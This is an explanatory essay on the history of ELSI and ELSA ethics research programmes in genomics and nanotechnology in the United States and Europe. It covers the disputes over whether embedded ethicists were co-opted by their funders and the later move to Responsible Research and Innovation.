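# European ELSA research programmes as a precedent for embedded AI ethics research

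## What is ELSA research, and how did Europe come to fund it?

ELSA research studies the ethical, legal and social aspects of a new science or technology while scientists are still developing it. Usually the body that funds the science also pays for the ELSA work, and the philosophers, lawyers and social scientists who do it keep in regular contact with the laboratories, sometimes working from a desk there. The European Union introduced the label in 1994. Over the following fifteen years, funders in Norway, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and Finland set up ELSA programmes, first for genomics (the study of whole genomes rather than single genes) and then for nanotechnology (engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre). The Netherlands, which ran large programmes in both fields, has since revived the label for artificial intelligence.

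The Europeans were adapting an American scheme called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social *implications*.

### The American set-aside

In the autumn of 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The project aimed to map and sequence all human DNA. *A Conjunctural Analysis of the Origins of ‘Embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how Watson promised "considerable emphasis" on ethics at the press conference on his appointment, recalling the misuse of genetics in Germany before the Second World War. Days later he promised ethics up to 3 per cent of the project's funds, which NIH officials had not agreed to.

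Karabin and colleagues doubt, with some reason, the claim in most histories that the announcement was an off-the-cuff remark. Biologists had argued publicly for much of the 1970s over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one species into another, and the dispute had left Watson worried that public alarm would lead to regulation of science. By 1988 official planning reports for the genome project already discussed social and ethical questions, and at a congressional hearing that year, with Watson present, the bioethicist Tom Murray had urged public and private funders to support research on them. As the project's director, Watson also wanted Congress to pay for it, which gave him a strong reason to offer something in response to these concerns.

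The ELSI programme opened in 1990, funded by a set-aside, a fixed share of the genome budget that could not go to sequencing. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the share rose from 3 per cent to 5 per cent in 1991, and that in 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" on ethical and legal questions. The Department of Energy, the NIH's partner in the project, spent 3 per cent, after Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would signal whether the department was serious. The NIH programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. A fixed share is practical because the ethics budget rises with the science budget and nobody has to win the argument for it again every year.

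Watson and Eric Juengst, the bioethicist who became the programme's first director, described the scheme in 1992 as an experiment based on an "ELSI hypothesis": that a science budget should include complementary funding for ethics and social research, and that this would support policy and make genomics better informed about society. Until then, American governments had relied on commissions and advisory panels, which decided what they needed to know and ordered the studies. In 1992 a House committee recommended a commission for the genome project too, to be paid for with part of the ELSI money. The hypothesis therefore contains two claims, the first of which could be true without the second: that a set-aside will produce good research on the consequences of a science, and that someone will then turn the research into policy.

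Critics disputed the programme's independence from the beginning, but some of its early research did influence practice. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed the programme from the 1990s, describe two cases in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. They are sympathetic to the programme, but their accounts are specific enough to check. In 1991 the programme called for proposals on carrier screening for cystic fibrosis, funded seven studies and had the investigators meet regularly as a consortium. Their results went to an NIH conference in 1997, and the professional colleges of obstetricians and medical geneticists based practice guidelines on the conference's recommendations. The second case arose within the sequencing work in 1995, when it became known that most of the DNA for the first reference genome would come from one person. The scientists saw no great problem,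 since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI researchers pointed out that if the donor were ever identified, the sequence would also expose the donor's relatives. Project staff and scientists then wrote a protocol for recruiting more donors and obtaining proper consent.

The programme still runs. In *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026), the NIH's genome centre, now called the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), proposes a further round of projects lasting up to five years.

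### From "implications" to "aspects"

The ELSA label arrived in Europe with the EU's Fourth Framework Programme, the multi-year research budget that began in 1994. In *Adapt or perish?*, Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) stress that funding agencies coined the term and researchers developed the practice afterwards. They give two reasons for changing ELSI to ELSA. First, "implications" suggests that science comes first and society deals with the results, whereas "aspects" leaves room for social choices inside the science itself. Second, Europe wanted something of its own alongside the American programme. The new name also helped researchers escape the criticism that ELSI was too supportive of genomics.

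Little besides the name may have changed. Ryan and Blok (2023), in *Stop re-inventing the wheel*, find no clear difference in method between ELSI and ELSA, only in emphasis, since "implications" tends to mean harms that somebody has to fix, while "aspects" can include benefits. Zwart and colleagues see a stronger tendency towards academic criticism in Europe, but they also defend the American programme against the charge that it avoided critical work.

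European funders had their own reasons to pay for ELSA research. Public resistance to genetically modified crops and foods had taught them that a technology can fail in society even if it works in the laboratory. Zwart and colleagues list this among the reasons for ELSA, along with the democratic argument that taxpayers should have some say in the research they fund. They add that the public is also the future market, so learning early what people will accept is commercially useful. Dissatisfaction with the existing disciplines also contributed. Policy-makers thought philosophy too remote and technology assessment too technical, and many people had come to regard professional bioethicists as a service department for scientists.

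National programmes followed, starting in about 2002. The table draws on Dolan and colleagues and on *Harvesting Results, Preparing for the Future* (2013), a closing report by the main Dutch centre, the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences.

| Where | Programme | Start | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ELSI Research Program | 1990 | Grants from 3, later at least 5, per cent of the NIH genome budget |
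| European Union | ELSA in the Fourth Framework Programme | 1994 | Research, stakeholder dialogue, education |
| United Kingdom | ESRC Genomics Network | 2002 | Cesagen, Innogen, Egenis and the Genomics Forum |
| Netherlands | Societal programmes of the Netherlands Genomics Initiative | 2002 | Open calls and a national centre |
| Norway | ELSA programme of the Research Council | 2002 | Genomics first, nanotechnology and new materials from 2008 |
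| Germany, Austria, Finland | ELSAGEN | 2008 | Joint projects across the three countries |

These were quite different from each other. The British body was the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a funder of social science, so the money did not come from a genome project. Its creations included the Genomics Policy and Research Forum of 2004, which *A Forum for ‘Doing Society and Genomics’* (Frow, 2009) describes as a new and experimental site for work on genomics and society. Norway came nearer to the American model. Its later biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes allocated between 2 and 5 per cent of their funds to ELSA, according to Dolan and colleagues. However, minutes of a Norwegian ELSA conference, published by NTNU (2015), the university in Trondheim, record that the ELSA part of nanotechnology projects should have been 3 to 5 per cent but was often 1 to 2 per cent.

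### Alongside, on call, or inside

Karabin and colleagues distinguish three working relationships that ethics funding can support. In the first, ethicists and social scientists win their own grants and run independent projects alongside the science. In the second, scientists consult an ethicist when they want advice. In the third, the embedded model, ethicists and social scientists belong to the scientific team or consortium itself. This model has grown the most in the last two decades.

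In practice, these arrangements differ in who chooses the research question and when. Researchers with independent grants can ask anything a review panel will fund, including whether the science deserves its budget, but they may learn of a decision only after it is published. Consultants work on problems that scientists have already recognised as ethical ones. Embedded researchers can watch their colleagues make choices that nobody has yet recognised as raising ethical questions, but they depend on those colleagues for access.

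Programmes mix the three, and the people in them are hard to classify. In *We have never been ELSI researchers*, Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014), writing from Norway, objected to a fashionable account in which ELSI scholars had dealt with the social questions and left the technical ones to scientists. They thought this was a poor generalisation about the field, and feared that making collaboration compulsory would narrow what researchers were free to ask.

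The usual definition of ELSA dates from 2009, when Hub Zwart and Annemiek Nelis named four features of ELSA research on genomics:

- Proximity: ELSA researchers take part, critically, in the scientific programmes they study.
- Anticipation: they look for social issues early, while scientists are still setting agendas and designing.
- Interactivity: they encourage stakeholders and members of the public to help shape the research agenda.
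- Interdisciplinarity: philosophers, bioethicists, lawyers and social scientists work across the borders of their fields.

Zwart directed the largest Dutch ELSA centre, so he is partly describing his own centre's work. Later versions of the list add a preference for case studies over large-scale socio-economic analysis, and for unusual sources such as novels and films. The preference for case studies matters because a researcher who follows one laboratory closely is well placed to notice how its members think about privacy or consent, but is likely to miss who profits from the industry.

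Anticipation faces a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change because little money and few habits depend on it, but nobody can yet tell what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms, laws and users have adapted to it, and change is slow and expensive. In genomics, some early work on possible effects proved useful. Early American grants on genetic enhancement and on editing the DNA that parents pass to their children struck some contemporaries as fanciful, but Boyer and McEwen note that the work now informs the debate on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. However, much of the medicine that people expected from the human genome was slow to come. In 2013, the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences called the genome sequence's immediate results for health "underwhelming",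 with hardly any drugs or therapies to show for the expense, so work done in 2003 to prepare society for such treatments was at least a decade early.

ELSA's answer to the dilemma, at best a partial one, is to have researchers work close to the scientists. A researcher who sees the work week by week does not have to rely on a single forecast of its effects, and can revise a guess while the scientists can still act on it.

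### Genomics in the Netherlands

The Dutch funded ELSA research on a scale that few other countries matched. In 2001 the government put €189 million into genomics and earmarked 4 per cent for its ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal aspects. The Netherlands Genomics Initiative (NGI), which took over the funding in 2002, invested €560 million in fifteen genomics centres over more than a decade and devoted 5 per cent of its budget to ELSA.

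Part of that share funded the Dutch research council's open calls for stand-alone projects, titled "The societal component of genomics research". The rest paid for a Centre for Society and Genomics, which opened in 2004 at Radboud University Nijmegen under Zwart with 20 projects and was renamed the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences in 2011. In 2008 the NGI combined the open calls and the genomics centres' own outreach under the leadership of the Centre for Society and Genomics. The resulting programme ran to 2013 and comprised about 50 projects at ten universities. Zwart and colleagues put the money available for research, communication and education at €25 million. Since 5 per cent of €560 million is €28 million, most of the Dutch ELSA budget seems to have passed through the centre, although the two figures may not cover the same years.

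The centre's official mission was to analyse, assess and improve the prospects for the "societal embedding" of genomics. Virtually every project involved some collaboration with a genomics centre. In 2011 a review committee singled out the ELSA researchers' regular meetings with the scientists, and their having "a desk in or close to laboratories", as a success factor. It called this approach a best practice for other programmes. The committee was reviewing for the NGI, which had paid for the centre, and the source for its praise is the centre's own report.

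The work of Daan Schuurbiers, whom the centre counts among its former researchers, best shows what a researcher might do at such a desk. *Social Responsibility in Research Practice* (Schuurbiers, 2010) starts from the obstacle that scientists commonly hold what he calls the neutrality view, that their job is to produce reliable knowledge and that society decides what to do with it. Funders cannot simply order them to think otherwise, because research depends on a good deal of freedom and the view is deeply rooted in scientific culture. Scientists have to be willing to reflect, but someone from outside has to prompt them.

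Schuurbiers responded by joining researchers in their laboratories. He carried out two "laboratory engagement studies", one in Delft and one in Tempe, Arizona, using a method called midstream modulation. "Midstream" refers to the research phase, after funders have chosen their priorities and before any product reaches users. During this phase, the ethicist works with the researchers and raises the social and ethical context of their work, so that they take a wider range of considerations into account in their decisions. Schuurbiers looked for two kinds of learning in these discussions. In first-order learning, researchers reflect within the existing research system, while in second-order learning they reflect on the system itself, including the values behind it. He also described the limits of embedding and treated it as one of three interventions, alongside codes of conduct and the training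 of scientists.

Other projects in the Dutch programme were less closely tied to laboratory work. One brought scientists, developers and end-users together to discuss new genomic tools for monitoring soil and water. Steven Flipse studied innovation in the industrial life sciences and built a software tool that scores a company's projects on social as well as technical and financial indicators. The centre worked with six of the genomics centres to develop six mobile DNA laboratories, which reached more than 100,000 secondary-school pupils. Some of the programme's findings were unwelcome to funders. Meggie Pijnappel and Zwart studied the search for alternatives to animal testing and found that funding strategies had avoided the conflict of values and used the word "alternatives" so broadly that no significant reduction in animal experiments followed.

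That last project is good evidence that working closely with scientists did not silence the researchers. The evidence that they changed the science is weaker. The results the Centre for Society and the Life Sciences chose to present are mainly concepts, advice to doctors and ministers, teaching material and public dialogue, with much less about genomics groups that changed their experiments.

### Nanotechnology and constructive technology assessment

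Dutch nanotechnologists set up their social research more informally. In 2002 David Reinhoudt, acting director of the national research consortium NanoNed, had noticed that the Americans were adding social studies to their nanotechnology programme, and he wanted to act before anyone demanded the same in the Netherlands. He asked Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology at the University of Twente, to spend a million euros on technology assessment, and required only a proposal of a few pages. The programme started in 2003, and government agencies, commentators and NanoNed's reviewers turned out to value its presence highly.

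Rip offered constructive technology assessment, which he and others had developed, rather than ethics in the bioethicist's sense. In traditional technology assessment, experts, often engineers, predicted a technology's effects and reported to policy-makers. The constructive version starts from the idea that a technology and its social setting shape each other as they develop. If that is right, the useful time to intervene is during development, and the people to involve are those doing the shaping. The analyst then acts as a go-between rather than as an expert delivering a verdict.

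In this method, the analyst studies a young field and the people in it, who fall into two broad groups. "Enactors" are trying to make the technology happen and tend to see the world as a series of obstacles to it. "Selectors", such as a firm that might buy a new nanomaterial, compare it with their other options. The analyst writes scenarios of how the field could develop, given what each group is likely to do. The analyst then brings the groups together at what practitioners call a bridging event, where they work through the scenarios and learn what the others want or fear.

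A doctoral project at Utrecht University put this into practice for lab-on-a-chip technology, which performs laboratory analysis on a chip-sized device. The project compared several versions of a workshop. It tracked how participants interacted during the workshops, checked two months later whether they had a broader and richer view of the field, and gathered accounts of which changes could fairly be attributed to the workshop. This kind of follow-up cannot show that the workshops led to better chips, but it can at least distinguish lasting effects on participants from temporary ones.

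NanoNed's assessment programme also considered people who neither made nor bought nanotechnology products. Lotte Krabbenborg wrote a doctoral thesis there on the role of civil society organisations in nanotechnology. Between 2009 and 2011 the Dutch government had a committee run a national public dialogue on the subject. The University of Groningen's announcement of Krabbenborg's thesis (2013) criticised the committee for evaluating the dialogue more by nanotechnology's visibility and the size of the audience than by what people had said. NanoNed's successor, NanoNextNL, kept a technology assessment programme from 2011, with Harro van Lente replacing Rip.

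The European Commission's 2008 work programme for nanotechnology, which Schuurbiers quotes, also called for research on the technology's ethical, health and environmental implications and, in the same passage, on its "societal acceptance". Some European projects of this kind were educational. Nanobio-RAISE, for instance, ran two advanced courses on the ethics of nanobiotechnology, with hands-on exercises for participants from a mix of disciplines. Later projects focused more on public events. NanoDiode, which ran from July 2013 to June 2016, organised exhibitions, stakeholder dialogues, school competitions and policy workshops, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Schuurbiers also took part in NanoDiode, by then as the founder of a consultancy for responsible innovation.

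## Did working inside science programmes turn ethics into legitimation?

The desk near the laboratory, which reviewers of the Dutch programme praised, is also what critics of this research distrust most. A researcher who depends on scientists for money and access may end up helping to sell their work. The literature has two words for this danger. Co-optation is the process by which critics come to serve the aims of the programme they set out to examine. Legitimation is the use of ethics research to make a programme publicly acceptable without changing it. In practice, people use these words for at least five separate complaints, and each needs its own evidence:

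- The science programme sets the ethicists' questions. Calls for proposals and vetoes can establish this.
- Dependence on the programme's money discourages criticism. This is hard to show, because it requires knowing what researchers would have written on someone else's money.
- The agenda narrows to consent, privacy and risk. Somebody has to count the funded projects by topic.
- The work makes a technology easier for the public to accept. Funders often state this aim openly, but an aim is not an effect.
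- The results never reach policy. Here one can look for laws and guidelines and trace them back.

Karabin and colleagues judge one American study by whether the researchers could ask if the science should go ahead, and on what terms. The same test suits all of these programmes. A programme that fails it can still produce useful work, but if nobody in the programme was free to ask that question, their silence is not evidence that the science was acceptable.

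The American ELSI programme failed half of this test from the start. According to Myskja and colleagues, its first director, Eric Juengst, wrote in 1996 that a programme for socially responsible genomics could not include research that questioned the Human Genome Project itself. He added that anyone was free to do such research with other money. ELSI researchers could still question the terms on which the project went ahead, and these soon caused a serious fight.

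### The Working Group's quarrel with Francis Collins

In 1989 the NIH and the Department of Energy set up an ELSI Working Group, with members from genetics, medicine, ethics and law, to plan the programme. Its duties included steering research and developing policy options. James Watson may never have wanted it to succeed at these tasks. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the group, recalled Watson telling a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews published this after falling out with the genome project's leaders, so her account calls for some caution, but Watson also told a historian that the ethics money was a way to "preempt the critics".

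Francis Collins took over from Watson in 1993. By then the ELSI programme had run for four years and spent $20 million, and many people were asking what it had produced. Scientific advisers to the genome project thought the ELSI work was too detached from the science. Collins partly agreed, and he took a much closer interest in the programme than Watson had. According to Andrews, in one funding cycle all but one of the programme's research projects dealt with the two genes that Collins's own laboratory was studying. Collins and his staff also put a genome scientist on the Working Group without the group's nomination or vote, and limited the group's budget and number of meetings.

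The Working Group and Collins quarrelled openly over race. In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, a book claiming racial differences in IQ scores, drew wide attention, and the group wanted to quickly publish a statement on its errors and pay for research on the social implications of behavioural genetics. Collins and his staff replied that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavioural genetics. They delayed the statement and vetoed a planned anthology on the subject. Andrews resigned in February 1996. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing its opinions, but said its autonomy was limited because it was "not a free-standing commission". Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily took the chair, asked that the group be made independent of the genome centre and suggested splitting the money evenly between genome science and research on its social consequences.

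In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to review the whole arrangement. In December the committee reported that the Working Group's mandate was too broad for any single body. It recommended a smaller committee to coordinate the grants and a separate federal committee, in the health secretary's office, to make policy on genetics. The Working Group's remaining members resigned, and its policy work had ended by 1997.

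Historians and participants disagree about the review. Boyer and McEwen, who helped run the programme, describe it in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* as part of routine five-year planning. Karabin and colleagues say that it confirmed Andrews's worry about autonomy, and one of their interviewees said that the genome centre's leaders had "managed to kill the working group". Dolan and colleagues offer two readings without choosing between them. Either Collins ordered the review to get rid of a group whose agenda had departed from the NIH's, or the review moved policy work to better-placed bodies, such as an advisory committee on genetic testing that reported to the health secretary from 1998. They add that few of these bodies were truly independent of NIH priorities.

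It is hard to accept that the review was entirely "routine", since Collins appointed the reviewers less than three months after the chair had resigned in protest at his interference. Their recommendation was still reasonable, because a committee inside a genome centre was badly placed to make national policy, as a House committee had already pointed out in 1992. Whatever the motive, the restructuring removed the only group of ELSI experts that could speak about the genome project in its own name.

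The episode is strong evidence that the science programme controlled the ethicists' questions. But the ethicists argued with their funder in public and then left, so it is weak evidence that funding made them timid.

### Two screening studies

A change in how the programme commissioned research shaped its later history. Karabin and colleagues compare two cases in which geneticists had found a gene for an inherited disease and health authorities had to decide whether to screen the whole population.

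Researchers linked a gene to cystic fibrosis in 1989. People mostly want to know whether they carry it to make decisions about having children, so screening soon became tied to abortion politics, and other NIH institutes did not fund studies of screening. The ELSI programme then helped fund the 1991 studies that later informed professional guidelines. The programme chose the subject, but the investigators designed their own projects, and the main purpose was to find and address the ethical and social problems of screening.

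The second disease was hereditary hemochromatosis, in which the body stores too much iron. Researchers identified a candidate gene in 1996. Treatment is fairly simple and effective, so genome scientists saw the disease as an ideal example for promoting screening. In 1997 the ELSI programme and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a workshop whose panel unanimously decided that screening everybody would be premature. The panel was unsure how common the disease was and how reliably the gene predicted it, and it worried about discrimination by employers and insurers. The NIH then commissioned the Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study (HEIRS), which cost $30 million and ran from 2000 to 2006. According to Karabin and colleagues' interviewees, the embedded model of ELSI research began with HEIRS.

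The 1998 call for proposals required the ethics research to examine how acceptable people found the screening, whether they had met discrimination or stigma, and how the results affected them and their families. The study had to be quantitative, which in practice mostly meant self-completed questionnaires, and the call specified at which points in the clinical work the ethics research could take place. The research did not cover people who would have refused screening. This was an important omission in a study of acceptability, because those who object most to a test are the least likely to turn up for it. The surveys found that people widely accepted screening and did not report discrimination, and the study's scientists took these findings as support for bringing genomics further into medicine.

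HEIRS therefore fails both parts of the test. The funder had settled the ethics researchers' questions before they applied, so they could not effectively ask whether screening should proceed or on what terms.

According to Karabin and colleagues, the study's findings led medical bodies to recommend against screening the general population. The guidelines, published in 2005 and 2006 as the study was ending, cited inconclusive evidence on the benefits and harms. Concerns about cost, insurance, links between the gene and race or ethnicity, and the psychological effect of the results also counted against screening. Karabin and colleagues accept that the embedded research influenced the recommendation. It probably deserves only modest credit, since the 1997 panel had reached much the same conclusion before anyone was embedded, and the weak medical evidence might have been enough on its own. Still,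 if the ethics component was meant to get screening approved, it did not work.

The contrast between the two cases is also less clear than it seems. Karabin and colleagues concede in a note that the cystic fibrosis studies could count as embedded research too, because they attached ethical questions to clinical work at several sites. If so, where the researchers were based would matter less than who wrote the questions and whether ethics was the main aim or one component among many. The genome institute presented HEIRS as a model for later screening studies, and it now often requires an embedded ELSI team in its large collaborative projects.

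### Did the money keep researchers quiet?

Critics often charge that working inside science programmes turned ethics into legitimation, but they document it poorly. In 2003 the political theorist Langdon Winner told the US Congress that researchers on the ethics of new technology "gravitate towards the more comfortable, even trivial questions", and that bioethicists rarely say no. Myskja and colleagues reply that if Winner meant that some ELSI projects were tame, he was surely right, but this does not matter much. If he meant ELSI research in general, they argue, the claim needs evidence, which neither he nor others who made similar claims supplied. They also note that other critics complain of the opposite, that scientists treat ELSI researchers as humourless nay-sayers.

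Michael Yesley, who had taken part in the American programme, made a fuller case in *What's ELSI got to do with it?* (2008). As Zwart and colleagues summarise it, he argued that the "richest bioethics program in history" was meant to advance genomics, not to assess it critically. He said it avoided subjects such as genetic reductionism (the idea that genes explain most of what people are), biological warfare, and whether genomics deserved its priority in the budget. He thought an advisory committee would have done better, because the programme's many publications were written by academics for other academics and had little bearing on policy.

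Zwart and colleagues answer the first part with an example of ELSI research, Lily Kay's critical history of how molecular genetics became entangled with the militarisation of American science after the war. They also cite the tables of contents of the field's journals as evidence that it does much more than help technologies gain acceptance. The example refutes the claim that ELSI avoided these subjects altogether, but it does not show how common such work was. A history of post-war biology is also a fairly safe kind of criticism, because it does not require any current programme to change.

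A better example comes from the early 1990s, when scientists could use stored tissue samples without asking the donors, as long as the samples had no names attached. ELSI-funded researchers questioned this practice, and in 1995, after a heated meeting, a group of them and other specialists recommended that scientists go back to donors for new consent or obtain a formal waiver. Many scientists complained that this would waste money and slow research down, but the recommendations became the basis for many of today's procedures. ELSI-funded researchers had placed a real burden on the science that funded them. However, the issue was consent, which is what critics say the agenda had shrunk to.

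There is at least some systematic evidence of that narrowing. A planning group that analysed the American grants in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic studies, and thought the type of grant might be partly responsible. Dolan and colleagues suggest that the genome institute may also give lower priority to work with no prospect of clinical use, because it wants its science to reach the clinic. They suspect that an updated review would find gaps in areas critical of genome science, but they did not do one.

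The HapMap Project, an international study of human genetic variation that began in the early 2000s, shows why it can be difficult to separate real influence from help with public acceptance. ELSI experts insisted that the scientists consult each community they wanted samples from, as well as obtaining each donor's consent. The consultations took a long time and frustrated some scientists, but according to Boyer and McEwen, they also helped protect the project from the accusations of biopiracy that earlier research had met. The ethicists had changed how the project treated people, and this made it easier to defend. This was not legitimation in the strict sense, which leaves a programme unchanged, but nobody involved could ask whether to collect the samples at all and still expect a place on the team.

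### Did the results reach policy?

Yesley's complaint about policy was too strong. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. They also trace its findings into a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the case where the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics over its gene patents. That committee succeeded the genetic testing committee that had inherited part of the Working Group's policy role. So the restructuring took away the ELSI experts' own platform, but their findings could still reach lawmakers and courts. The Myriad case also partly settles the disagreement between Yesley, who wanted an advisory committee in place of academic research, and Zwart and colleagues, who asked how policy could improve without such research. In that case both were needed, since the committee's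 report drew on the studies and brought their findings to the Court.

Lists like this record the laws that followed ELSI research, but nobody can be sure which of them would have passed without it.

Dolan and colleagues think that a set-aside in a science agency's own budget can support good scholarship, and point out that there was almost no literature on the social impact of new technologies before the set-aside. But they want agencies outside the NIH to make national science policy. They also think it is a mistake to require research programmes to prove a direct effect on policy, and would rather funders said plainly who should take the findings to policy-makers. They write partly from a Stanford centre that the ELSI programme has funded since 2019, which makes their criticism more persuasive than their praise. Two of them also helped to write Karabin and colleagues' history, so the two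 accounts are not entirely independent.

*Invigorating ELSI* (2025), an article in *Trends in Genetics*, describes the programme's policy impact as still controversial after 35 years. It proposes practical ways to increase that impact, drawing on sociological studies of technology and on ELSI scholars' criticisms of their own field.

### What European researchers reported

The American history does not show what happened in Europe, where programmes had different funders, some of them social science councils. The main European accounts contain nothing like Andrews's resignation. They are mostly ELSA researchers' reflections on their own work, with much less archival and interview evidence than Karabin and colleagues collected.

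In September 2008 the Dutch Centre for Society and Genomics hosted a workshop for ELSA researchers from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Reporting on it the following year in *The rock 'n' roll of knowledge co-production*, Stegmaier wrote openly that governments, funding agencies and industry had learnt, to some extent, that research and new products need "organized responsibility" if society is to accept them. This supports the charge that acceptance was an aim. Stegmaier found no simple answer to who set the questions, because researchers developed top-down programmes in ways that their designers could not have foreseen. The article, best read as a sympathetic insider's report, appeared in an *EMBO Reports* series on what the University of Twente's *A new on-line dossier in EMBO reports* calls "convergence work", meaning efforts to bring the life sciences and the social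 sciences closer together.

Fern Wickson and colleagues were harsher, writing in 2014 of ELSA's "pathologies". Zwart and colleagues take up the word and concede that scientific programmes often set the ELSA agenda in advance, and that scientists had a say in which problems the researchers would address. Critics also accused the field of staying too close to medical ethics, with its focus on autonomy, privacy and risk, and of neglecting global justice and what counts as natural. To counter too much closeness to scientists, Zwart and colleagues propose dialogue, in which scientists comment on drafts and the researchers test their judgements against the replies. This should catch mistakes, but it does little about an agenda that scientists fixed before the project began.

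Zwart had directed the Dutch centre, and the article's stated subject is ideas about ELSA, not what researchers did. The 2011 review of the Dutch programme praised its closeness to the laboratories but did not settle whether that closeness weakened criticism. The centre's study of animal testing, which criticised funders' strategies, remains the best sign that a Dutch researcher could question the funders' terms.

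British social scientists working in synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, had a different complaint. In a 2012 manifesto that came out of seminars funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, Andrew Balmer and colleagues said that funding rules and institutional habits confined them to narrow roles, such as predicting the consequences of work that others had designed. They wanted closer and more experimental collaboration with scientists. The manifesto is evidence of how they felt about their position, but it did not survey what ELSI researchers had done. Myskja and colleagues made it a main target of their warning against compulsory collaboration.

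Myskja and colleagues already saw a danger of ethics becoming legitimation in Norway, where the Research Council was moving money from a dedicated ELSA programme into large biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes. At a conference whose minutes NTNU published, participants heard that ELSA researchers and scientists should work closely together and that "interaction is the goal". Myskja and colleagues complain that some of the council's calls were limited to experiments in collaboration, which excluded other imaginative proposals. They want independent, external scrutiny alongside the integrated projects, because collaboration can hide differences of power. All three had received grants through several of these calls, and their article draws on a report commissioned by the Norwegian ELSA programme. They present the grants as proof that they have no selfish motive. The grants support that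 claim for their complaint about the calls, but not for their defence of ELSA as a whole, since they work in that field.

Forsberg (2014), in *Institutionalising ELSA in the moment of breakdown?*, gives a candid account of the incentives behind ELSA research. Forsberg helped to organise a conference of Norwegian ELSA researchers in Oslo in December 2012, when the researchers already knew that their programme would end in 2014, and used the minutes to examine how their network could survive. Small grants for ELSA research, Forsberg writes, had allowed funders of controversial technologies to show social responsibility and get good publicity. Forsberg recommends using this incentive by showing scientists and companies that they can gain credibility from working with ELSA researchers, but also warns that the field would lose its purpose if good publicity became the main reason to fund it.

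The researchers in Oslo worried about who would control their research questions. Forsberg expected that they would find it harder to set the terms of their own research inside a technology programme, and that programme boards might treat it as a tool for innovation. One discussion group at the conference wanted to keep the ELSA programme, with room for both basic and integrated projects, so that researchers would stay autonomous. The minutes record the opinions of people who were about to lose their main source of money, and some of those opinions were perhaps held by only one person. They are still useful evidence about dependence, because they show researchers discussing in advance how to make themselves attractive to the scientists they would study. Forsberg suggests that they start with laboratories that welcome them, but concedes that the most hostile laboratories need ELSA research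 most.

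## Why did Responsible Research and Innovation replace ELSA?

The European Commission had already moved on from ELSA to Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) by the time the Norwegian researchers met in Oslo. Its officials began using the term in about 2010 and made RRI a priority across Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Zwart and colleagues point out that funders had once again coined a term before anybody had settled what it meant. Three interpretations soon competed: a philosopher's argument about the purpose of innovation, a set of working habits for researchers, and a checklist for officials.

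### What RRI means

René von Schomberg's *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) sets out the argument. Von Schomberg worked in the Commission's research directorate but wrote in a personal capacity. His starting point is that modern states check that a product works, is well made and is safe before a company can sell it, but nobody checks whether it is worth having, because the market is supposed to decide that. Public research budgets have the same gap. Officials justified them with forecasts such as 3.7 million new jobs by 2025 if Europe spent 3 per cent of its GDP on research, and the forecast was the same whichever technologies the research produced.

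Von Schomberg therefore wanted public funders to define the "right impacts" of research and steer towards them. Europeans disagree about what a good life is, so he took the aims from the Treaty on European Union, which its members had agreed democratically. He defined RRI as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and "societal actors" become "mutually responsive to each other" and consider whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The treaty is the weak point of this approach because it lists a highly competitive market economy alongside social justice and environmental protection without ranking them. A funder who cared only about competitiveness could still claim to be following it.

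Von Schomberg's examples show that he also had cost in mind. The Dutch government spent €300 million over 15 years on an electronic patient record system, did not address privacy until late, and had to abandon the project in 2011 when the senate voted it down. He counts this as irresponsible innovation, even though the purpose was legitimate.

British research funders promoted a different version, which Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They developed it partly by working with an early research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It has four dimensions, which a Commission expert group that included Stilgoe also adopted:

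- Anticipation: researchers think through the various things that could follow from their work.
- Reflexivity: they examine their own ethical, political and social assumptions.
- Inclusion: they involve users, campaign groups and others, to widen the range of expertise and opinion.
- Responsiveness: they are able to change direction when the work does not match what society needs, or when people contest it on ethical grounds.

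The last dimension matters most for the charge of legitimation, because a project could do the other three thoroughly and still proceed as planned.

In Horizon 2020, Commission officials worked mainly from six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics, and governance. These are easier to measure than reflexivity, but a project can publish openly and recruit a gender-balanced team without anyone discussing what the research is for. Von Schomberg's central question had largely disappeared, as had sustainability and justice, which were not among the keys.

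### Was ELSA only a constraint?

In a 2012 interview that Zwart and colleagues quote, von Schomberg said that RRI treats ethics "as a stimulus, not as an obstacle". In his account, ELSA researchers looked for a technology's undesirable effects, while RRI starts from the benefits people want from the technology and follows the whole process from research to production and distribution. Elsewhere he proposed using standards and certificates to hold companies accountable, and using ethics as a design principle, for instance by building privacy protection into a product.

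Zwart and colleagues call this picture of ELSA a caricature, and the Dutch record supports them. Early involvement and contact with stakeholders were among ELSA's defining features, and constructive technology assessment depended on both. Zwart and colleagues also review the expert group's four dimensions and find that ELSA had been doing much the same for a decade.

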